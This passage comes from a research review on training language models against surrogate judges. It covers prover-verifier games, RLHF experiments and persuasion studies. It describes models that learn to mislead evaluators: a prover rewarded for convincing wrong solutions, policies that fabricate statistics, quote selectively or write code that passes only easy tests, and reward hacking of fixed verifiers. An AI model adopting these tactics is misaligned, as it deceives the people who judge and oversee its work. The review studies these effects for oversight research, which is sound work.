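Stopping the correctness-only model's training earlier might have achieved some of the same benefit. Its solutions became harder to check as training went on, and it ended up more accurate than the helpful prover. If training had stopped when it matched the helpful prover's accuracy, its solutions might have been nearly as legible. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped sooner, but they know of no principled way to choose when. A comparison at equal accuracy would show how much the verifier contributes.

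The sneaky prover's flaws became subtler over the rounds. An early solution to a problem about selling lemonade rambles about the meaning of the word "lemonade". In a later one, two flatmates have 1,150 square feet to paint, and a gallon of paint covers 400. The solution's only error is giving 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three.

People also found the later flaws harder to spot, though the evidence for this is weaker. In an earlier pilot, 10 contractors had a minute to judge each solution, and their accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions was fairly high but fell over the rounds. They judged the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could have produced the same decline, and Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed. But the contractors' accuracy did not change significantly over successive rounds from a prover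 trained without roles, which counts against fatigue. The deception therefore probably transferred to people, but the sample is too small to show how strongly. The sneaky prover was rewarded for deceiving, but training can also mislead evaluators when deception is not part of the objective, as the next section describes.

### What retraining the verifier adds

Every round starts from the same models and gives the verifier the same amount of training, but the verifier's examples change from the starting prover's ordinary mistakes to a mixture that includes deliberately convincing ones. The first round therefore tests a fixed surrogate. Human accuracy rises after that round, which is the paper's best evidence that retraining helps people, although the comparison isn't perfect because the rounds also differed in length.

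Kirchner and colleagues measured how much the verifier improved by training new sneaky provers to attack it. These attacks needed more training steps against verifiers from later rounds. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until round 4. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute resisted every attack after the first round, within the 8,000 training steps tested.

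They also trained a prover without roles, rewarding it only for the verifier's score, until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct. They then retrained the verifier on that prover's solutions and repeated the process. The prover's accuracy generally took longer to collapse in later rounds, so retraining made the verifier harder to exploit even without a sneaky role. The pilot found no significant change in human accuracy with this prover. A surrogate can therefore become more robust without the text written for it becoming easier for people to check, although the pilot could easily have missed a modest improvement.

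Other experiments compare fixed and retrained surrogates more directly, but without people. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on mathematics with a reward model that could see the correct answer. With a fixed reward model, the policy's average accuracy on five tests fell from 54.9% to 38.9%, as the policy learned to earn almost the maximum reward for worse solutions. When they updated the reward model throughout training, accuracy instead rose to 58.0%. The updated reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of solutions stayed at about 89.7% throughout, so this standard test of the surrogate did not reveal the 19-point difference between the trained policies.

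Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained policies over four rounds, using a large reward model in place of human labellers. In each round they collected its judgements on the latest policy's answers and trained a new, smaller reward model. Combining the data from all rounds worked best, but retraining on newer examples helped even when the amount of data stayed the same.

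Some over-optimisation remained, and the gains levelled off after about three rounds, which fits Gao and colleagues' untested estimate that each extra round adds less. Wolf and colleagues also found it safest to restart the policy from its original state in each round, as Kirchner and colleagues had done. Policies that continued from an over-optimised predecessor often failed to recover.

### How weak the verifier should be

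A stronger surrogate can reduce the need for retraining. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies trained with fixed verifiers to answer medical questions. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, quality on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200, and a quarter of the gain was lost by step 450. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b, quality was still improving at the end of training.

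However, a verifier can be too strong for training a prover to write legibly. When Kirchner and colleagues used a verifier as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but its solutions were hard to follow, and the verifier did not become more robust over the rounds. They suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself. A capable verifier may also fill in missing steps that a hurried person needs to see.

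A verifier can also be too weak. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. In one problem, Aliya is three years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The problem asked for the father's age, which is 45. The prover wrote a long string of phrases about introducing "useful notations" and concluded that the answer was 385 dollars.

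Training went well when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. Kirchner and colleagues tuned the process for only one verifier size, so better settings might widen that range. It is also uncertain how the range applies to people, because their ability to check a solution doesn't correspond to any amount of compute.

### The legibility tax

The helpful prover answered fewer problems correctly than the correctness-only model, and Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. OpenAI reports that the game improved accuracy about half as much as training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the correctness-only model.

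One likely cause is that the prover works out the answer in the same text that the reader checks. A messy calculation may help the prover but confuse the reader, so pressure to write clearly can interfere with solving the problem. Kirchner and colleagues suggested training a second model to turn the rough work into a clear solution.

Kim and Lee first train a solver for correctness alone and then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's working for the verifier. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer, and its reward is highest when that answer is correct and the verifier rates the explanation as convincing. In its sneaky role, it is given the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one.

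| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Prover trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of test problems, so it lost almost none of the solver's accuracy. The comparison with the ordinary game probably overstates the advantage. Kim and Lee point out that their ordinary prover had no separate space to reason before writing its solution, which may account for part of its low score. Letting one model think privately before explaining might therefore reduce the loss of accuracy without a translator.

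Kim and Lee did not test the explanations on people, and one of their examples suggests that they should. In it, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator calculates 42 and 126 and then gives the answer as 168. The sneaky translator writes almost the same two steps but answers 126. Kim and Lee describe the faithful version as shorter and more direct, but it leaves out the addition, which is the one step that separates the correct answer from the incorrect one.

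Their verifier had about a fifth as many parameters as the translator, a much smaller gap than in the OpenAI experiment. Perhaps the verifier could do the addition itself and so didn't need to see it written out. Most adults could do it too, but a solution to a harder problem might omit a step that people can't fill in.

### Harder problems and human readers

Grade-school problems suit this method unusually well because their solutions follow a standard pattern and a program can check the final answer. The program can't check the reasoning, so a solution that reaches the right number through a faulty step counts as correct. The contractors were told to judge the whole solution, so anyone who rejected a solution for such a step would have been marked wrong.

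*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) extended the cycle of training and retraining to competition proofs, which often have no final answer to compare. Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a verifier learned to predict the scores and list each proof's flaws. At first the verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score but inventing the flaws, so Shao and colleagues trained another model to check whether the listed flaws were real.

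As the prover improved, the verifier examined each new proof many times. A proof received a low score if enough of the analyses behind that score passed the second check, and full marks if no examination found a genuine fault. In the last two rounds, these automatic labels replaced the mathematicians entirely. Expert graders later confirmed that the finished system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. This shows that a verifier can be retrained without known answers, but the experts graded the proofs' correctness, not how easily a person could check them.

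Text that helps a small model may not be clear to a person. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave small models partial reasoning from 12 larger ones and measured how often the small models then reached the right answer. Reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 was the third most helpful, even though it was long and repetitive. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), R1's reasoning was the most useful for training other models, but people rated it the hardest to understand and the most frustrating of the kinds they read. The two papers used different tasks and comparisons, so they don't contradict the result at OpenAI, but they suggest that the agreement between small models and people depended on the kind of text and on how researchers trained the model that wrote it.

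Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the main human experiment. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026) still cites Kirchner and colleagues for the effect on human raters. At 45 seconds each, the experiment's 15,983 judgements took at most 200 hours of contractors' time, so many research groups could afford to repeat it with harder problems, a translator and a correctness-only model of equal accuracy.

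## Answers that persuaded evaluators without being correct

Kirchner and colleagues rewarded their sneaky prover for passing off wrong solutions as right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that policies can learn to mislead people without being instructed to. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a policy against a stand-in for human judgement. Stiennon and colleagues used it to train a policy to write summaries, and people disliked the results when the policy was trained too hard against the stand-in. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, people approved of the policies' answers more often after training, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct.

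### Two tasks and three rewards

In the reading task, the policy received a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The questions came from QuALITY, a dataset in which three to five people with no time limit determined the correct answer to each question. The policy was a version of Llama 2 7B, the model that Band and colleagues also used.

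Wen and colleagues trained this policy twice, each time against a different reward model. The task-specific reward model was trained on 8,525 human verdicts on answers with arguments. The general reward model was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a request to two models and pick the better reply. Neither reward model was given the passage, and this omission later became a main point of dispute.

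In the programming task, the model DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a collection with an average of 34 tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model. In a pilot, they noticed that evaluators mostly ran a few simple tests of their own, 2.4 per program on average. They therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

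A fixed rule thus took the place of a trained surrogate and predicted evaluators' verdicts well. Its verdicts correlated with theirs at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two evaluators. True correctness predicted evaluators' verdicts less well, with a correlation of 0.49. The rule was a good surrogate partly because it missed the same bugs that evaluators missed, so training against it rewarded answers that contained those bugs.

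### The human study

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used 35 native English speakers from the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Ten computing and engineering students judged the programs. The researchers had first hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programs, then dropped those who were careless, cheated or agreed blindly with the model, so the rest were probably harder to fool than most.

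Evaluators had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For programs, they had ten minutes each and could write and run tests. In each task, they judged answers to 250 questions from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which version of the model had written them. They rated their confidence that each answer was right as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and Wen and colleagues counted anything above 50% as approval.

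In the reading task, a correct verdict paid $3 and an incorrect one $1.50. In the programming task, a verdict given with full confidence paid $9 if correct and $1 if incorrect, a verdict given with 75% confidence paid $4 or $2, and "unsure" paid $2. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a proper scoring rule. An evaluator whose verdict is right with probability p expects 1 + 8p dollars for claiming full confidence and 2 + 2p for claiming 75%, so full confidence pays more whenever p is above one sixth, and even someone with no idea would do best by claiming certainty. The payments still rewarded finding the right answer, so the approval figures are useful, but we shouldn't treat the stated confidences as forecasts.

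### Where the extra approval went

| Reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, about 100 in each comparison. Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. After the policy was trained against the task-specific reward model, evaluators made more errors than they would have by guessing at random.

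For the general reward model, Wen and colleagues report that correctness fell by 1.8 points, while approval rose by 9.4 and evaluators' errors rose by 7.4. Let W be the change in the share of all answers that were wrong but accepted, and R the change in the share that were right and accepted. Then W + R = 9.4. Errors consist of wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected, so W + (−1.8 − R) = 7.4. Solving gives W = 9.3 and R = 0.1, so almost all of the extra approval went to wrong answers. The programming figures suggest the same, since approval and errors rose by nearly equal amounts.

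The error rate rose for between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, so a few gullible people can't explain the increase. Evaluators didn't try less hard, either. They used the full three minutes in the reading task, and they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs than on the starting policy's and wrote slightly more tests for them.

### How the answers changed

Both versions of the reading policy invented evidence, but what the starting policy invented was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. One question was about the effect of redirecting funds towards open-access journals. The starting policy gave a vague argument for the wrong answer, that publishers would have more money. The trained policy supported the same answer with fabricated statistics, and an evaluator wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

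Other arguments relied on selective quotation from the passage. For one story, the question was whether the Belphins, who govern Earth, are robots or aliens. Both the starting policy and the trained policy wrongly chose aliens and quoted the story in support. An evaluator saw that the starting policy's quotation didn't rule out robots, but accepted the trained policy's quotations as the evidence needed. The trained policy also defended the same answer throughout, whereas the starting policy sometimes switched answers partway through its argument.

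The trained policy's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on tests instead of reading the code. In one problem, the program had to determine whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. The starting policy's program looked at the previous two customers without checking that they existed, and evaluators easily spotted the error. The trained policy's program was also wrong, but it avoided that mistake and passed all five tests the evaluator wrote.

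In another case, the trained policy's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the starting policy's program. The evaluators wrote their tests after training, so the policy could not have learned them. Training on two easy tests had produced programs that tended to pass other easy tests.

### Was this ordinary training?

Wen and colleagues presented their method as standard. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute this after inspecting the code and rerunning part of the reading experiment. They accept that training on human approval can reward a policy for misleading people, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback. But they argue that the policy in the reading experiment could learn little besides misleading people.

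The code cut each passage so short that GPT-4o judged 86% to 88% of the shortened versions insufficient to answer the question. In the rerun, each policy ended up choosing one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. When the policy can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognise it, training can increase the reward only by making the policy's arguments more persuasive.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the policy and the general reward model. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1 8B and had the policy reason before answering. The policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the difference in accuracy, but the newer model or the new prompts also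 mattered.

According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were intentional, because real evaluators also have limited information. This is a fair reason to withhold the passage from a reward model that represents a hurried person, but a poor reason to withhold it from the policy, which the paper doesn't mention doing.

People in Wen and colleagues' study did accept more wrong answers from the trained policies, and the dispute doesn't change that. But it does weaken the reading task as evidence about what ordinary training produces. Chandna and colleagues didn't have people read their policy's answers, so we don't know whether its remaining errors were also more convincing.

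They did not retrain the programming policy either. The code shortened about a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit of 384 tokens per program may have encouraged dense code. But Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. The programming result is therefore the stronger of the two. However, it comes from only ten evaluators, and the rise in their error rates was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

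Time pressure probably made the effect larger. At an ordinary reading speed, a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read, so evaluators, who had three minutes, had to trust the argument or search for a few phrases. They were wrong more than 40% of the time even before reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or compare evaluators of different ability. They also tested only one finished policy per reward, so their results don't show whether stopping training earlier would have avoided the problem.

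Both policies had only about seven billion parameters. Today's much stronger models would answer most of these questions correctly, but people might find their remaining errors harder to detect.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some support from another setting. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, but misleading language also increased on a shopping benchmark. The increase covered empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). These figures describe the responses and don't measure what readers came to believe.

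### Approval, correctness and forecasts

The table compares three rewards for text in which a policy argues for one of two possible answers to a question. Approval is 1 if the reader is more than 50% confident in the policy's answer, as in the human study. Correctness is 1 if that answer is right. The logarithmic score depends on the probability that the reader gives to the true answer.

| Policy's answer | Reader's confidence in it | Approval | Correctness | Logarithmic score |
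|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 1 | 1 | −0.105 |
| Right | 50% | 0 | 1 | −0.693 |
| Wrong | 50% | 0 | 0 | −0.693 |
| Wrong | 90% | 1 | 0 | −2.303 |

Suppose the policy can only guess, as was usually the case with the shortened passages. An argument that makes the reader 90% confident in the policy's answer gets full approval every time, but its average logarithmic score is −1.204, worse than the −0.693 from leaving the reader undecided.

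Band and colleagues' surrogate reader couldn't check facts any better than these reward models, but it didn't have to, because the scoring rule compared its forecast with the true answer.

Rewarding correctness alone also removes the incentive to mislead, and Damani and colleagues describe it as a standard choice for training models to reason. Wen and colleagues tried it on both tasks and had evaluators judge answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and evaluators accepted far fewer wrong answers than they had after training for approval. But in the reading task they often said they were unsure, because the reward gave the policy no incentive to explain its answer well. A forecast-based reward would have provided that incentive, since a correct answer scores higher when the reader believes it.

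This protection covers only the questions asked during training, and someone has to know their answers. If the policy had chosen the right answer about open-access journals and supported it with the same invented statistics, a reader who became confident in that answer would have given it a high score, despite also coming away with false beliefs about the economics of publishing. Developers could add questions about such details, but they would need to know which ones to ask about. Advice is harder still, because its value often depends on events that haven't happened when the reader rates it.

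### Ratings given after the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, addressed this difficulty by postponing the rating. In ordinary RLHF, someone who rates advice has to predict how it will turn out, and a chatbot can raise its rating by making the rater too optimistic. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a simulated user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision. Another language model, the "world model", then simulates the outcome before an evaluator rates the conversation. These ratings provide the preferences for training.

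Their main setting was a shop. A customer who needs a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, can buy one of three products or nothing. The chatbot sees a table of prices and features, but the customer has to ask the chatbot about them. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product earns the best possible score, 1. Llama 3.1 70B played both the evaluator and the world model.

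With Llama 2 7B as the chatbot, training on immediate ratings led to an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 but an average utility of −0.71. Only unsuitable purchases score below zero, so at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something that lacked what they needed. Training on ratings given in hindsight lowered the average rating to 0.41 and raised utility to 0.18.

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama 3 8B on 200 people recruited online, using ten shopping scenarios. Participants received a product requirement, asked about products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

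| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, people's first ratings did not correlate significantly with utility, so a developer who collected only first ratings would have missed the problem.

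The difference in outcomes is large, but participants were shopping for imaginary products to meet assigned requirements. The experiment also had no group that used the original Llama 3, so it can't show how much of the difference came from hindsight training helping people and how much from ordinary training harming them.

How well the method works elsewhere depends on the world model. Liang and colleagues argue that its mistakes do limited harm because it predicts outcomes without seeing the conversation, so the chatbot can't improve the prediction by being persuasive. In simulations, using the chatbot's own underlying model as the world model still gave a utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger model. Hiding the conversation protects well against deception, but not against errors that both models share. If both wrongly treat a medicine as safe, the simulated patient recovers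 and the bad advice earns a high rating. In the shop, the outcome depended on a feature already listed in a table, so it was unusually easy to predict.

The simulation also has to run for enough steps. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N steps changes the estimated difference between two policies by at most γᴺ⁺¹D/(1 − γ), where D is the range of possible rewards at each step and γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9 and D = 1, the bound is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. It covers the error from leaving out later consequences but not from simulating earlier ones incorrectly. They also acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

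A forecast-based reward could use the same information when the outcome is known, as in the shop. Before buying, the customer would state the probability that each product has the required feature, and the reward would measure how well those probabilities matched the table. This would penalise false confidence even when the customer bought nothing. Liang and colleagues compared hindsight ratings only with immediate ones, so it is not yet known whether hindsight ratings or forecast-based rewards would help shoppers more.

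## Political messages and advertisements chosen by predicted response

A reward model can learn from a text's effects on its readers, such as a changed opinion or a click, instead of from their judgments of the text. It then resembles a surrogate reader, which also predicts an effect of reading, but an opinion or a click doesn't have to match any fact. Two large projects trained reward models on such responses and then tested the resulting texts on people.

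### Predicting a change of opinion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, had 76,977 adults in the UK talk with language models. Each participant read a policy, such as cutting carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if living costs rise, and answered three questions about it on a scale from 0 to 100. A model then argued for the policy over two to ten turns, and the participant answered the questions again. A control group talked with a model about a non-political topic, such as cats and dogs. The persuasive effect is the difference in average support between the two groups after the conversation, in percentage points.

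Hackenburg and colleagues used data from the first of three experiments to train a reward model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model learned to predict, from the conversation up to each turn, how persuasive the whole conversation would be. To keep it from memorising its training data, they also trained it to predict the participant's next reply, any thumbs-up for the latest message, and the participant's later ratings of the conversation.

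The training set contained 56,283 conversations. The main text attributes them to GPT-4o, but the supplement describes them as the complete data from the first experiment, which also included Llama and Qwen models. The supplement is probably right, since only about 33,000 of the persuasive conversations in that experiment were with GPT-4o. The description of the training does not report how accurately the reward model predicted opinion change in new conversations, so the evidence that it works must come from its effect on people.

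In the later experiments, the reward model chose replies during live conversations. For each reply, the persuading model produced 12 candidates in the second experiment or 20 in the third, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. By the earlier formula for best-of-n selection, choosing from 12 candidates moves each reply ln 12 − 11/12, or 1.57 nats, away from the model's ordinary output, and choosing from 20 moves it 2.05 nats. These amounts add up over a conversation, so with 12 candidates per reply, an average conversation of seven turns moves about 11 nats. Matching that with a single choice among complete conversations would require about 160,000 of them.

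Even so, selection can make any one kind of reply at most 12 times as common, while reinforcement learning has no such limit. If 1% of a model's ordinary replies contain a certain false claim, at most 11.4% of the selected replies can contain it.

### The effect on participants

The table shows the persuasive effect of each model with and without selection.

| Model | Experiment | Without selection | With selection | Change |
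|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Second | 5.93 | 8.97 | +3.04 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Second | 7.64 | 9.76 | +2.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | Second | 8.38 | 8.09 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Second | 8.55 | 8.40 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4.5 | Second | 11.44 | 11.50 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Third | 8.62 | 8.89 | +0.27 |
| Grok-3 | Third | 9.05 | 9.66 | +0.61 |
| GPT-4.5 | Third | 10.51 | 11.78 | +1.27 |
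| GPT-4o (March 2025) | Third | 11.76 | 12.74 | +0.98 |

Hackenburg and colleagues had trained the two Llama models themselves for ordinary conversation. Selecting replies increased these models' persuasive effect by 2.32 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.89 to 2.75. It raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, slightly above that of the much larger GPT-4o. They randomly chose which participants got selected replies, so this is strong evidence that optimising against a surrogate can change what real readers think.

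Selection had a much smaller effect on the commercial models, changing their average effect by −0.08 points in the second experiment and +0.80 in the third. These results don't conflict, because the second experiment tested the commercial models on only about 4,000 people and its interval, −1.05 to 0.88, includes the third experiment's estimate. Pooling the two gives a gain of 0.63 points. The larger number of candidates in the third experiment explains little of the difference. If candidates' scores are normally distributed, the best of 20 averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.63 for the best of 12.

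Imitation worked less well than selection. When the researchers trained the Llama models to copy 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, the effect rose by only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance. Whether one conversation changes one person's mind depends on many things besides the wording, so many of those examples had probably succeeded by luck. A reward model can average out some of that luck by learning from failures as well as successes.

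Personal information helped only slightly. In about half the conversations, the system received details such as the participant's initial opinion and reasons, as well as age and party in the later experiments. Across all methods of using them, these details added 0.43 points. A surrogate that predicts a typical person's response may therefore capture most of the available gain, at least in short political conversations.

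### Too little variety to choose from

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that selection did little for the commercial models because their candidate replies were too alike. Developers had already trained these models heavily, which tends to make a model's replies more consistent.

If variety alone explains the difference, the real effects of the Llama models' candidates must have varied about 3.3 times as much as those of the commercial models' candidates in the third experiment. This estimate treats a whole conversation as one choice and assumes that predicted and real effects both follow normal distributions. Picking the candidate with the highest prediction then raises the real effect by c × r × s on average, where c is 1.63 for 12 candidates and 1.87 for 20, r is the correlation between predicted and real effects among the candidates, and s is the standard deviation of their real effects.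 The gain of 2.32 points for the Llama models implies that r × s was 1.42, and the gain of 0.80 for the commercial models implies 0.43. If r was the same for both, the ratio of these values is the ratio of their standard deviations.

The researchers support their explanation with a chart of how widely the reward model's scores varied for each model. The chart can't confirm it, because scores are also close together when candidates differ in ways the reward model can't detect, which would be a problem with r rather than s.

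Still, the main alternative explanations fit the results poorly. Unfamiliar writing is an unlikely cause, since GPT-4o held more than half of the conversations in the training set and selection barely helped it. There also does not seem to have been a limit on how far people could be moved, because the two most persuasive models gained the most in the third experiment. Without selection, Llama 3.1 405B was less than a point behind GPT-4o, yet selection added over 2 points for Llama and almost nothing for GPT-4o.

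The experiment's design also limited variety among the candidate replies, because each conversation was randomly assigned one of eight persuasion strategies and every candidate followed it. Yet the strategies differed a lot in their effects. Compared with simply telling a model to be persuasive, instructing it to supply facts and evidence increased persuasion by 2.29 points, while instructing it to listen at length before arguing lowered it by 1.53 points. The gain from the facts-and-evidence prompt was nearly as large as the gain from selection for the Llama models, and almost three times the gain from selection for the commercial models in the third experiment.

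Hackenburg and colleagues expect that choosing among replies written under different strategies would work better. This would also test their explanation, because the candidates would become more varied while the reward model stayed the same. A surrogate reader is also limited by how much the drafts vary. If every draft gives the same answer with the same confidence, even a perfect surrogate can't improve the result.

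### More claims, slightly less accurate

The researchers used GPT-4o to extract every checkable claim and a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with the average ratings of two professional fact-checkers.

With selection, the Llama models made 1.15 more claims per conversation, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 percentage points. For the commercial models in the third experiment, the number of claims rose by 0.32 and the accurate share fell by 0.30 percentage points. Either of these smaller changes could be due to chance.

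The reward model had no information about accuracy, but it could learn that people respond to facts, or to claims that look like facts. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.30 points of persuasion. At that rate, 1.15 more claims would account for only 0.35 of the 2.32 points that selection added. Most of the gain must therefore have come from something else, perhaps which points the replies made or how well they answered the participant.

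False claims were probably a by-product of persuasion, not its cause. In one condition, the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to invent evidence whenever that would be more persuasive than the truth. Compared with the ordinary instruction to use facts, the share of inaccurate claims was 2.51 points higher and the persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower, though the difference in persuasion could be chance. This is a weak test because the instruction changed accuracy so little. In the rest of the data, however, conditions with more false claims were also no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims.

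Hackenburg and colleagues found that accuracy was much worse in the 500 conversations whose combination of model, prompt, training and personal information predicted the largest effect on opinion. These conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points and contained an average of 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. Across all conversations, the average was 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate.

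A question such as whether Britain should cut its emissions to zero has no true answer, so a participant's opinion can't be scored for accuracy. The reward model would give the same reward for moving one person towards a policy as for moving another away from it. The experiments also measured support for policies rather than beliefs about the facts behind them, so we don't know how many of the false claims participants came to believe.

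### Advertisements trained on past clicks

People can report a new opinion in a survey without acting on it. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, used an action, clicking on an advertisement, as the response. Their model, AdLlama, is part of a tool that Meta offers advertisers. An advertiser writes a text, such as an invitation to visit a bookshop, and the model suggests variations. The advertiser can run up to five texts for one ad, and Meta's delivery system favours those that perform best.

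The training data came from an older feature in which advertisers wrote all the variations themselves. The picture, title and target audience stayed the same across variations, so Jiang and colleagues attributed differences in clicks to the text. They formed about 7 million pairs of texts, each with at least 2,000 views, and trained a reward model to predict which text in a pair had the higher click-through rate, the share of views that led to a click. They also tried predicting the rate itself, but that model was worse at ranking similar texts.

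The reward model picked the right text in about 57% of new pairs, when guessing would give 50%. Clicks are a noisy measure, which limits how high this score can be. Suppose one text has a true click-through rate of 3.1% and another has 3.3%. After 2,000 views of each, the better text will be ahead only about 64% of the time, so even a perfect predictor would seem to be wrong on more than a third of such pairs. The delivery system may have added to the noise by showing the two texts to somewhat different people.

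The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the policy on the reward model's scores, with a KL penalty. They also penalised length, because the policy tended to write overly long texts. The score kept rising, but after a certain point the texts became irrelevant or repetitive. To choose a version from before this over-optimisation, the researchers used a second reward model, trained on a different part of the data, and a small number of human judgements. The human judgements were the more independent check, since two reward models trained on the same kind of data can share the same mistakes.

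The Facebook test compared AdLlama with Imitation LLM v2, the model from which its training had started. Imitation LLM v2 was a version of Llama 2 7B trained to imitate ads that a larger model and human contractors had rewritten, following instructions such as "make actionable". The test therefore measured what training on clicks added to an imitation model, not how AdLlama compared with advertisers' own writing.

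For ten weeks in early 2024, 34,849 advertisers in the United States had access to one of the two models, assigned at random. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher for advertisers with AdLlama (p = 0.0296), a rise from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%. The standard error implies a 95% interval from 0.7% to 13.2%. The 6.7% estimate adjusts for differences between advertisers, such as their past click-through rates. Without adjustment, the rates were 3.04% and 3.44%, about 13% apart. AdLlama probably increased clicks, but the size of the increase is quite uncertain.

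### How advertisers' choices affect the result

Facebook users saw a suggestion from AdLlama only if an advertiser selected it. Advertisers could also edit the suggestions, borrow ideas from them or ignore them. The 6.7% figure covers all the ads that an advertiser created during the test to prompt an action such as a click or purchase, including any without generated text. Because the researchers randomised advertisers, the figure is a fair estimate of what happens when Meta offers them AdLlama, but not of how AdLlama's wording affects a reader.

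Some of the gain may have come from the number of variations. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more of them, 19.9 on average instead of 16.8, but did not create more ads. This gave the delivery system more texts to choose from for each ad, which can increase clicks even if the average text is no better. For example, if the click-through rates of an ad's texts are normally distributed and the system always finds the best one, adding a fourth text to an ad with three raises the expected click-through rate of the best text by 0.18 standard deviations.

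Advertisers also acted as editors. They had good reason to reject suggestions that described their product wrongly or read badly, so some of the policy's failures probably never reached users. The test therefore measured the policy combined with a human editor, and the same policy might do worse if its texts went straight to users.

These choices could also make 6.7% an underestimate of the wording's effect. Only about 26% of the advertisers had created an ad with generated text in the three months before the test. If many continued to write their own text, their ads would have reduced the measured difference between the two groups. Meta could isolate the effect of the wording by taking one text from each model for the same ad and showing each user one of the two at random.

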